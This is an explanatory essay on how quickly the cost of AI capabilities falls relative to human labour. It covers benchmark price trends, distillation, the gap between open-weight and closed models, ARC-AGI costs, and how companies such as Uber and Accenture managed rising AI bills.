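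The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models, and the smallest, for the programming test SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models. A model whose price changed counts more than once. The main estimates leave out any model that was worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would not choose it. The mathematics test is a practice version of the AIME.

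| Benchmark | Models | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 | 35 |
| AIME | All | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| AIME | Open-weight | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 | 30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the price decline as 5- to 10-fold a year. The programming result, on SWE-bench Verified, is the closest of the three to paid work but also the weakest, because its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. When they kept models that a sensible buyer would avoid, the declines shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond, 7-fold on AIME and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

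The open-weight results let them separate the causes. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell its use, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. A faster decline among all models than among open-weight ones then suggests shrinking profit margins. For hardware, they assumed that the same computing performance gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall splits into:

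3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) = 5.3

On AIME, the same calculation gives yearly factors of 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The algorithmic factor is therefore about 3 on both tests, while the competition factor varies so much that it may be mostly noise. "Algorithms" here covers everything other than hardware and competition, including better training data. The hardware figure may be slightly too high, because the Epoch AI work behind it describes performance per dollar as improving by 30% a year. Using that factor of 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

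### The best model gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The price of a given score can still fall during that time. Suppose the best model scores 60% and costs $1 a run. A year later, a model that scores 60% costs 10 cents, but the new best model scores 80% and costs $5. An employer whose work requires a score of 60% now pays a tenth as much, while one whose work requires 80% can use AI for the first time, at five times the price of last year's best model.

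These benchmarks contain the same questions every year, so the cost of having people answer them doesn't rise. The increase in AI's cost therefore makes it less competitive with people, whereas an increase due to longer tasks might not, because those also cost more when people do them. But the trend is based on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark, and the questions are short compared with most jobs.

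Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast benchmark scores improved, with and without holding the cost of the run fixed. On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and by 0.68 with it, so about half of the progress was associated with more expensive runs. The adjustment reduced the yearly rate less on AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.1 to 0.89. This may be because training with practice problems, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run, helped more on those two tests.

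However, the finding of one half depends on the sample, which was 53 data points for models worth buying at their price. Among the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, scores rose by 1.00 a year with or without the adjustment. Scores and prices both rose over time in this group, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better methods.

### Two coding benchmarks

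A 2025 analysis covered two coding benchmarks, including WeirdML, which has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks and allows a model five attempts at each, with feedback in between. Matching GPT-4's WeirdML result from June 2023 cost about 60 cents a task with GPT-4 itself. Two years later, it cost 0.14 cents a task with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

The analysis tracked the lowest cost of reaching each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in steps of five percentage points, and set each starting cost to 1 so that one trend line could fit them all. Costs halved about every two months, which is about a 65-fold drop per year. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, costs halved every 1.4 months.

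The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on the fitting method. An ordinary regression treats the dates as exact and the costs as noisy, and the reverse regression does the opposite. When the points are widely scattered, the two produce different slopes. For WeirdML they give yearly declines of 33-fold and about 150-fold. For Aider Polyglot, which had little more than a year of data, they give 31-fold and over 3,000-fold. The Aider result shows that costs fell quickly, but it is of little use for estimating a parity lag.

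Both benchmarks count the cost of the whole task, so token use can't explain why these declines are faster than those Gundlach and colleagues found. The WeirdML data start a year earlier, and the method follows each score from the day a model first reached it. Later data suggest that costs fall fastest soon after that day.

### Measurements from late 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) updates Epoch AI's work with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It adds reasoning models and measures the cost of reaching a given score instead of the price of a token. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives annual declines of 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics and 7-fold to 10-fold for game puzzles.

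The price of a given capability falls more slowly over time. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of achieving that score falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. If the quarterly rate declined steadily between those two points, the cost would fall about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. At that pace, AI that initially cost 10 times as much as a human for a job would reach parity in about seven months.

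In one striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in 2025 at 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score in 2026 for $0.0004, about 700 times less. But 30 cents pays for only 18 seconds of a scientist's time at $60 an hour, and the questions are difficult, so o3 was almost certainly cheaper than a scientist already. The 700-fold drop therefore makes AI more profitable to use for this work but does not bring forward the date at which it can compete with people on cost. It is still unclear whether prices fall as fast for work where AI starts out more expensive than a person.

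The decline is also not always steady. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that Roodman's FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. This is hard to reconcile with the threefold fall on the same test during 2025, unless the two analyses used different scores. A buyer waiting for a particular ability to get cheaper could wait through a period when its price barely changes.

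*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post on CatalystNeuro's company blog, gives a faster decline, about 30-fold in a year, based on Artificial Analysis's cost per task.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Zhu used 21,024 list prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. At constant quality, the price per token fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money. Half of the decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

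Zhu's index describes the whole market, including models that offer poor value, while an employer replacing a worker would look for the cheapest model that can do the job. The index also uses list prices and leaves out discounts for cached input, which can cut an agent's bill by a factor of ten or more. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's dataset. This result therefore doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

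### Where the savings come from

If attention is left aside, the cost of a task is roughly:

tokens × active parameters × cost per parameter per token

In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divide technical savings into those that reduce the number of active parameters (the ones used to process each token) and those that reduce the cost per parameter. The cost of a task is the product of these two quantities and the number of tokens used, so halving all three cuts the cost to an eighth.

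A developer can reduce the number of active parameters by training a small model on much more text than would be economical if training were the only expense. In distillation, the developer first builds a large model and then trains a small one to imitate its output. The small model doesn't have to learn everything from scratch, so it can perform nearly as well as the large one on the tasks it was trained for.

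Sparse models, usually called mixture-of-experts models, have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. They contain groups of parameters called experts, and a small component chooses which experts handle each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses about 3% of its parameters at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models offered the best value among open-weight models at medium and high scores, while ordinary dense models were the cheapest way to get low scores. They suspect that an expert stops being useful below a certain size. The sparse models in the sample were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

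A developer can train a model to reach the same answer with fewer reasoning tokens. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic did this between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with token use on FrontierMath falling from 43 million to 5 million. That is a much larger saving than most changes in list prices.

Better serving software lowers the cost per parameter. Providers can share each fetch of the parameters among many users, use speculative decoding, and store each parameter with fewer digits (quantization) so that the chips have less data to move. Grouped-query attention makes long contexts cheaper by having several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache.

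Newer chips also lower the price of a given capability, and agents may benefit more than one would expect from the chips' arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of that gain may come from software, but hardware probably contributes more for agents than the factor of 1.43 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed.

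Prices can also fall because providers accept smaller margins. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this stops once price reaches cost, while technical improvements can continue. Subsidies from investors probably don't explain much of the fall in Anthropic's prices. The company's margins imply that its computing cost per dollar of revenue fell by about two thirds between 2024 and the end of 2025, which would not happen if it were funding lower prices with growing losses.

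### Why the estimates differ

Measuring the price per token instead of the full cost of a result explains only part of the disagreement over how fast prices fall. Epoch AI compared the two measures for six of its 2025 trends, and the largest gap was between a 200-fold annual fall in the full cost and a 400-fold annual fall in the token price.

The measured rate of decline depends more on the period and the level of performance. When Epoch AI excluded prices from before January 2024, its median rate rose from 50-fold a year to 200-fold. Gundlach and colleagues, whose data start in April 2024, found much slower declines overall, but costs still fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models usually reached the high scores more recently, so this fits a pattern in which the price of a capability falls fast at first and then more slowly.

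Training to the benchmark can make any of these declines look faster than it is. A developer can raise a small model's score by training it on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, or on problems that closely resemble them. The measured price of reaching that score then falls, but an employer whose work differs from the test gains little because the model is no better at that work. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that using knowledge of a benchmark in training seemed to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines it measured began.

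Zhu tried to measure how much leaked benchmark questions distort estimates of the price decline. Of the nine benchmarks that could be tested, six showed a pattern typical of questions leaking into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under two of the three statistical treatments it lowered the estimated yearly price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 on a natural-log scale. A reduction of 0.51 would turn a fall of 59% a year into one of 32%. Leaked questions can therefore greatly exaggerate how much cheap models have improved, even when the benchmark ranks models correctly.

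The table applies the main estimates to three starting cost ratios.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Lag from a ratio of 2 | From 10 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 54 months | 108 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low | 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high | 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |
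| WeirdML | 65-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

The Gundlach et al. and Roodman rows are the best guide for an employer because they measure the cost of a result and track models that a buyer would choose. The cost of using AI for real jobs may fall more slowly than the cost of using it to answer benchmark questions, because developers have less opportunity to train models for those jobs.

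Failures and checking also delay the point at which AI becomes cheaper than human labor, because falling token prices don't lower the reviewer's wage. If an agent succeeds half the time and each check costs 24% of the human price, as in GDPval, the price of a run must fall to 26% of the human price before the employer breaks even. If a run starts at ten times the human price and its price falls tenfold a year, that takes 19 months, compared with 12 months to match the human price.

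## Whether falling prices reach the newest capabilities

An employer who wants to replace a worker may need an ability that AI has only just acquired. Using that ability could at first cost far more than employing a person, and its price might fall more slowly than the price of having AI answer test questions.

Setting the cost ratio after t years, R/Fᵗ, equal to 1 gives a parity lag of log R / log F. If R is already below 1, as in METR's tests, there is no lag. If R is 20, the lag is 2.7 years when the price falls threefold a year, 1.9 years when it falls fivefold and 1.3 years when it falls tenfold. Doubling R to 40 adds only four to eight months at these rates, so the lag depends more on how fast the price falls than on the exact starting ratio.

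Prices may not keep falling at a constant rate. Suppose the price falls tenfold in the first year, and each later year's factor is the square root of the one before, giving 3.2-fold in the second year and 1.8-fold in the third. An ability that starts at 20 times the human price would then reach parity after 1.6 years, instead of 1.3 at a steady tenfold yearly decline. But the total decline could never exceed 100-fold, so an ability that starts at 200 times the human price would never reach parity, although the steady decline would get it there in 2.3 years. Roodman's measurements are less worrying because so much of the fall comes early. The yearly decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, and at those rates an ability that starts at 20 times the human price would reach parity in under ten months.

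### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord has a reason to expect higher starting ratios in future. Developers build reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that RL helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. In the first reasoning models, RL added roughly 1% to the cost of training and improved answers somewhat even at the same length. A larger gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which made each use about 30 times as expensive.

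He compares spending on RL with spending on inference using OpenAI's charts for o1. On the AIME, 100 times more RL raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it from 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL, or 10,000 times more. A chart from the launch of o3 fits this estimate, with 10,000 times more RL raising the score on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%.

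Developers could afford such increases because RL at first used very little computation compared with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pre-training computation increases the total by only 9%. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Grok 4 appears to have reached that point by July 2025, according to a chart from xAI. Ord concludes that developers have nearly run out of cheap gains from RL and will have to rely on longer reasoning, which users pay for with every query.

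Some of Ord's evidence also shows that RL makes older abilities cheaper. He notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, and he attributes this to GPT-5's additional RL. A buyer who was satisfied with o3's results could get them from GPT-5 with about a third of the tokens.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI accepts that RL makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs useful, but doubts that the resulting cost will last. Its main example is FrontierMath, where the cost of reaching 27% fell threefold over eight months in 2025, from o4-mini at a high reasoning setting to GPT-5.2 at a low one. In this case, reaching that score required long reasoning only temporarily, but one pair of models on one mathematics test is weak evidence about agents in general.

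Epoch AI's example of a $50,000 web interface that costs $500 two years later uses the fast end of its estimates. At the slow end, a fivefold fall each year, the job would cost $2,000 after two years. If a person would charge $5,000, AI would match that price after one year at the fast rate and 17 months at the slow one.

Epoch AI also thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on too little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of its o1 charts, and the slopes depend on a handful of points. Better training methods could also make RL more productive. In one study Epoch AI cites, added computation raised scores more than twice as steeply under a newer RL method as under GRPO, a standard one. If OpenAI achieved the same improvement, 100 times more RL would help about as much as 100 times more inference. But the study used far less computation than OpenAI's models did, so the result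 may not apply to them.

Ord's argument is mostly about the starting ratio of AI cost to human cost, and Epoch AI's is mostly about how fast AI costs then fall, so both could be right. Suppose the starting ratio for new abilities triples every year, the low end of the growth that Gundlach and colleagues found in the cost of record-setting benchmark runs, and each ability then gets five times cheaper every year. Once the starting ratio is above 1, each year's new abilities take about eight months longer to match human cost than the previous year's, so affordable abilities would advance at only about 60% of the pace of the newest ones. Starting from METR's 3%, the ratio would pass 1 after a little over three years. METR's data showed no such growth, so Ord's argument gives a reason to watch the starting ratio but doesn't show that it is rising.

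### Whether small models can do general work

Distillation lowers prices, but Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities as agents, however much their developers distill into them. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of smaller Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
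|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, but loses most of R1's ability on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25%. Someone who tracked only the MATH score would conclude that R1's ability had become much cheaper. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the full range of its teacher's abilities.

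Prices would keep falling after models reached a minimum size, because chips would still improve and models could still learn to reason more briefly. But if only better hardware were lowering costs, at the 1.43-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a cost ratio of 20 would take more than eight years to fall to parity. Models don't seem close to their minimum size for the abilities that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within about a year.

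Distilled models may also be brittle, doing well on familiar tests but worse on other work. CAISI (2026), a US government body that evaluates AI models, has relevant results, although they cover cheap models in general, not just distilled ones. It used two software tests, the public SWE-bench Verified and its own unpublished PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language.

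| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, are within 8 points of GPT-5.5 on the public test but 34 and 37 points behind on the unpublished one. The tests involve different kinds of programming, so training to the public test may not fully explain why the gap widens. Still, an employer who chose a cheap model by its public score could find it much less capable than expected.

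A lower success rate can cancel a large saving on tokens. At the prices CAISI lists, the 100-step run that costs $4.99 on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about 54 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, if it took the same number of tokens. If the expensive model succeeded on 78% of tasks and the cheap one on 44%, and a person charged $60 to check each result, an accepted result would cost $83 with the expensive model and $138 with the cheap one. If software could check the work for free, the costs would be $6.40 and $1.23. Cheap models are therefore most useful for work that software can check.

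### Why the newest models stay expensive

Many buyers keep paying for the best model even after cheaper ones improve. The newsletter Interconnects describes its author as one of them and explains that the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, keep making more valuable tasks possible. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at SemiAnalysis still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of benchmarks. Such preferences keep a company's AI bill high, but they don't lengthen the parity lag for a particular job. A restaurant owner whose agent does the accounts well can keep using it when a more expensive one comes out, provided someone still sells it.

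The average price of top models can therefore stay high while each ability gets cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Mingdeng Du, sorts models into three groups by their price per million input tokens and estimates how long prices in each group take to halve.

| Group | Input price per million tokens | Time to halve | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9-fold |
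| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6-fold |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2-fold |

At the flagship rate, a ratio of 20 would take more than 15 years to fall to parity. But the estimate comes from only 12 prices, and the fitted line explains just 3% of their variation. Grouping models by price also hides much of the decline, because a model whose price drops below $5 leaves the flagship group and a new, expensive model takes its place. In Du's own example, the price per million input tokens fell from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a 3.7-fold fall each year, even without allowing for the later model's greater ability.

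Du's price history for reasoning models shows the same replacement. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55, or 96% less, but OpenAI then launched the more capable o3 at $10. Du infers that o1's price was high because OpenAI lacked competition, not because o1 was expensive to run. That is plausible for o1, but Du compares prices per token, which can't show how the cost of a task changes when a newer model also needs many more tokens to do it.

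### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Competition lowers the price of an ability soonest when an open-weight model acquires it. Most estimates from 2026 put this between four and ten months after the ability first appears.

The longest estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones come from tests that developers can't see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first passing a score and an open-weight model first passing the same score, usually in steps of five points. The gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The analysis suggests that the gap is probably larger on real work, because developers train on tasks that resemble benchmarks. Some of the gap on private benchmarks could arise because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose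 software may make them perform slightly worse.

Other groups have measured the gap with combined indexes, agent tasks and hacking tests. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 465* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's results for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later measurement of the same skill.

| Measurement | Kind of test | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
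| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Long tasks for agents | 4.8 and 6 months |
| AI Security Institute, in Clark | Narrow hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |

It is unclear whether the delay is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI development. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the first reliable agent. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, when R1 came out. Cloutier and colleagues have only three eras to compare, and their result depends on which model they count as the start of each. GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on their agent tests, stayed ahead for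 six months.

Open-weight models that catch up with the frontier don't always make the work much cheaper. Tunguz calculates that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about 15% less than GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. An open-weight model can also need more tokens. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that Moonshot's benchmark scores for K3 come from its maximum reasoning setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Competition can remove a developer's extra profit within months, but large models still cost a lot to run until someone trains a smaller or more efficient one.

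### The falling cost of ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles show how quickly a very expensive ability can become cheap. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize has since recalculated these costs using the price of a later OpenAI model. People charged about $5 a puzzle, so o3 cost about 5 times as much as a person at the lower score and about 900 times as much at the higher one.

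By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 65.7% at 51 cents a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Grok 4 scored about 68% at around $1. Both were much cheaper than a person, although neither quite matched the score of o3's cheaper setting. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls negligible. Even if that cost was just under $5 a puzzle, it was about 900 times lower than the cost of o3's expensive setting 19 months earlier. If costs fell tenfold a year, a drop that large would take almost three years.

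Developers had good reason to train for the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set. A second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses the same format and is also easy for people. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9% on it at 73 cents a puzzle, and Grok 4 scored roughly 16% at $2 to $4. The price had therefore fallen for a narrower ability than solving unfamiliar puzzles in general.

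Eleven months later, GPT-5.6 also passed 90% on the second version at negligible cost. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games, it scored only about 9%, up from 0.43% for GPT-5.5. A model with that score could not substitute for a person even if its tokens were cheaper.

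## What companies did when the bills rose

Many companies' AI bills rose sharply in early 2026, even though the price of a given capability was falling. Average monthly spending on tokens among customers of the payments company Ramp grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. ("Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible.) By spring some executives were comparing their AI bills with their payrolls, and by summer several large firms were trying to limit employees' spending on AI.

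### From flat fees to metered use

Many firms used to buy AI like other office software, for a fixed monthly fee per user. That suits a person who types each question, but an agent can make hundreds of calls to a model from one instruction. Willison (2026) estimated that his monthly use would cost about $1,000 at token prices from each of Anthropic and OpenAI. He paid each company $100, on subsidized individual plans that large companies can no longer buy. A company whose engineers used AI as he does would pay about ten times as much per engineer under metered billing.

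*Why AI Spending Is Soaring* (Daly, 2026) quotes the head of a cloud management company as saying that firms once paid $20 or $100 a seat and now pay $800 to $1,000 a month for a developer's coding tools. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that GitHub moved Copilot to usage-based billing, which shocked heavy users. For AI features built into other software, Ramp's *Business spend signals* reports that the median business with usage-based billing spends 10.6 times as much as one that pays only by the seat. Some of that gap probably exists because heavy users choose products with usage-based billing.

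### Nvidia, Uber and Steinberger

The best-known comparison with wages came from Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at the chipmaker Nvidia. In April, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quoted him as saying of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Catanzaro gave no figures. His remark is weak evidence about what agents cost, because his team also does AI research and "compute" may well include training models and running experiments. The head of the startup Mercor made a more relevant claim when he said the company spends more on tokens for internal agents than on its employees (Bellan, 2026, *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI*).

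Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. Willison points out that Uber would have set that budget in 2025, before anyone could know how popular coding agents would become. Running out early shows that Uber underestimated use, but not that agents cost more than engineers. But Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, questioned the spending, saying it was hard to link higher Claude bills to more value for customers.

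Uber then capped each employee's spending on coding agents at $1,500 a month for each tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Some reports wrongly described this as a limit on an employee's total spending. An engineer who used two tools could spend $36,000 a year. Willison compares this with the median pay of Uber's software engineers in the US, which is $330,000. The two-tool total is about 11% of that.

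The largest bill with published details belongs to Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. His three-person team ran about 100 coding agents on the project and used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, at a price of $1,305,088.81, or about $13,000 per agent. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that the agents ran in a fast mode, and that turning it off would have cut the bill by more than three quarters, to around $300,000, or $3,000 per agent.

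A US software engineer earns roughly $16,000 a month (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). At that salary, Steinberger's agents would have had to replace about 82 engineers to cover their cost in fast mode, or 19 at normal speed. The Next Web compares their output to that of a mid-sized engineering team but doesn't measure it. Steinberger works for OpenAI, which covered the bill as research, so nobody had to decide whether the work was worth the price.

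### What most firms spend

Such bills are far from typical. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reported AI spending per employee at more than 70,000 US businesses. Figures for later months come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. All figures are group medians for monthly spending per employee.

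| Period | Top 1% of firms | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in June | $7,449 | $611 | $11.38 |
| July | $7,976 (revised) | $650 | $11.95 |
| August | $7,205 | Not given | Not given |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

In June, even the top 1% of firms spent less than half of an engineer's pay. By October, their spending had risen by more than a third, to about 64% of Dina's $16,000. The median firm's spending rose by 43%, but only to about the price of one chatbot subscription per employee.

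The top figure may include more than what staff spend on their own work. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts tokens bought through programming interfaces and rented AI chips as well as subscriptions. A small startup that sells an AI product pays for its customers' tokens, which makes its spending per employee very high. Kharazian describes the top 1% as mostly tech, finance and technical service companies backed by venture capital. The figure also changes a lot because the group is small. Ramp first published about $7,400 for July, then raised it by 8% when late transactions arrived.

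Ramp's customers are also more technical than most businesses. In August, 56% of them paid for AI, while a US Census Bureau survey found that 22% of businesses used it, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site summarizing TechCrunch's reporting. The median for American firms is therefore probably lower than Ramp's, and may be zero. Ramp sells software for controlling AI costs, so it has a reason to draw attention to them.

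### Caps, cheaper models and shorter contexts

Uber's own account, *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, gives the most detail on how a company controlled its bill. Uber treats its spending as the product of six numbers: people using agents, sessions per person, messages per session, model calls per message, tokens per call, and price per token. It measures each number and tries to reduce it separately.

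From February, the number of employees using agents each week grew sevenfold and weekly requests grew 9.4-fold, while total spending "relatively stabilized". The average cost per request fell by 89% if spending was flat, and by 79% even if spending doubled. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reported in August that Uber's costs had fallen.

Lower market prices can explain only part of that fall. The 41% drop in Ramp's average token price between March and September would let a company make 1.7 times as many requests for the same money. The remaining factor of about 5.5 would have to come from using fewer tokens per request or getting a better price than the average buyer. Some of it may reflect a change in users rather than a saving, because Uber's new users came from every department and someone in marketing probably sends smaller requests than an engineer does.

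Uber used to have a fixed default model but now chooses models by testing them on benchmarks. It also keeps cached text for as long as engineers typically pause during a session, so it loses the caching discount less often. A dashboard flags more than a dozen kinds of wasted spending.

Another change shortened the context. Agents need descriptions of the tools they can call, and Uber had been loading these into every session, whether or not the agent needed them. Its agents now look them up through a command line. If the descriptions took up 20,000 tokens (an invented figure), a 100-step run would read 2 million tokens of them. That would cost 40 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price for cached input, or 8% of the $5 run described earlier. Long contexts also matter in practice, since Steinberger's agents averaged about 79,000 tokens per request.

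Other companies changed which internal budget pays for AI. In October, the consulting firm Accenture began to fund $29 a month per person for Claude centrally and charge anything above that to projects. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Accenture denies that it set a firm limit. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece that argues against rationing AI, also cites Accenture's finding that fewer than 10% of users and workflows account for most of the bill in nearly every deployment the firm examined. A cap can therefore save a lot of money without affecting most staff, but it may also stop the few people who have found the most valuable uses.

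Some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the company-wide default. Buyers also resisted the most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, which in its first month made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the money they spent there. Ramp concluded that businesses were "hitting their limit on AI spend", but total spending later reached a new peak in October. The share going to the most advanced models also rose that month, from 67.7% to 69.5%. Firms seem to have been unwilling to pay Fable 5's price for routine work, while still paying for top models for other work.

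There is less evidence on whether firms shut down idle agents. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Agents running around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on Sundays. Companies may have stopped leaving agents on over the weekend, but Sunday's share would also fall if many new employees began using AI on weekdays.

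### Whether total use fell

Total use kept growing. Spending per employee in the top 1% of firms fell by almost 10% in August, but Ramp noted that many engineers take holidays then. In October, total AI spending rose 1.65% from September, while the average token price fell 21% over about the same period. Spending on OpenAI's tokens rose 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's rose 0.5%. If that price drop applies to both companies, businesses bought over a quarter more tokens from them. Daly reports that Google's model services were processing over 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter, 40% more than in the second and more than four times as many as a year earlier.

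But spending has grown much more slowly since the year it rose 13-fold. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) lists cheaper and more efficient models as one of the forces holding growth down.

### Costly replacement, extra work or waste

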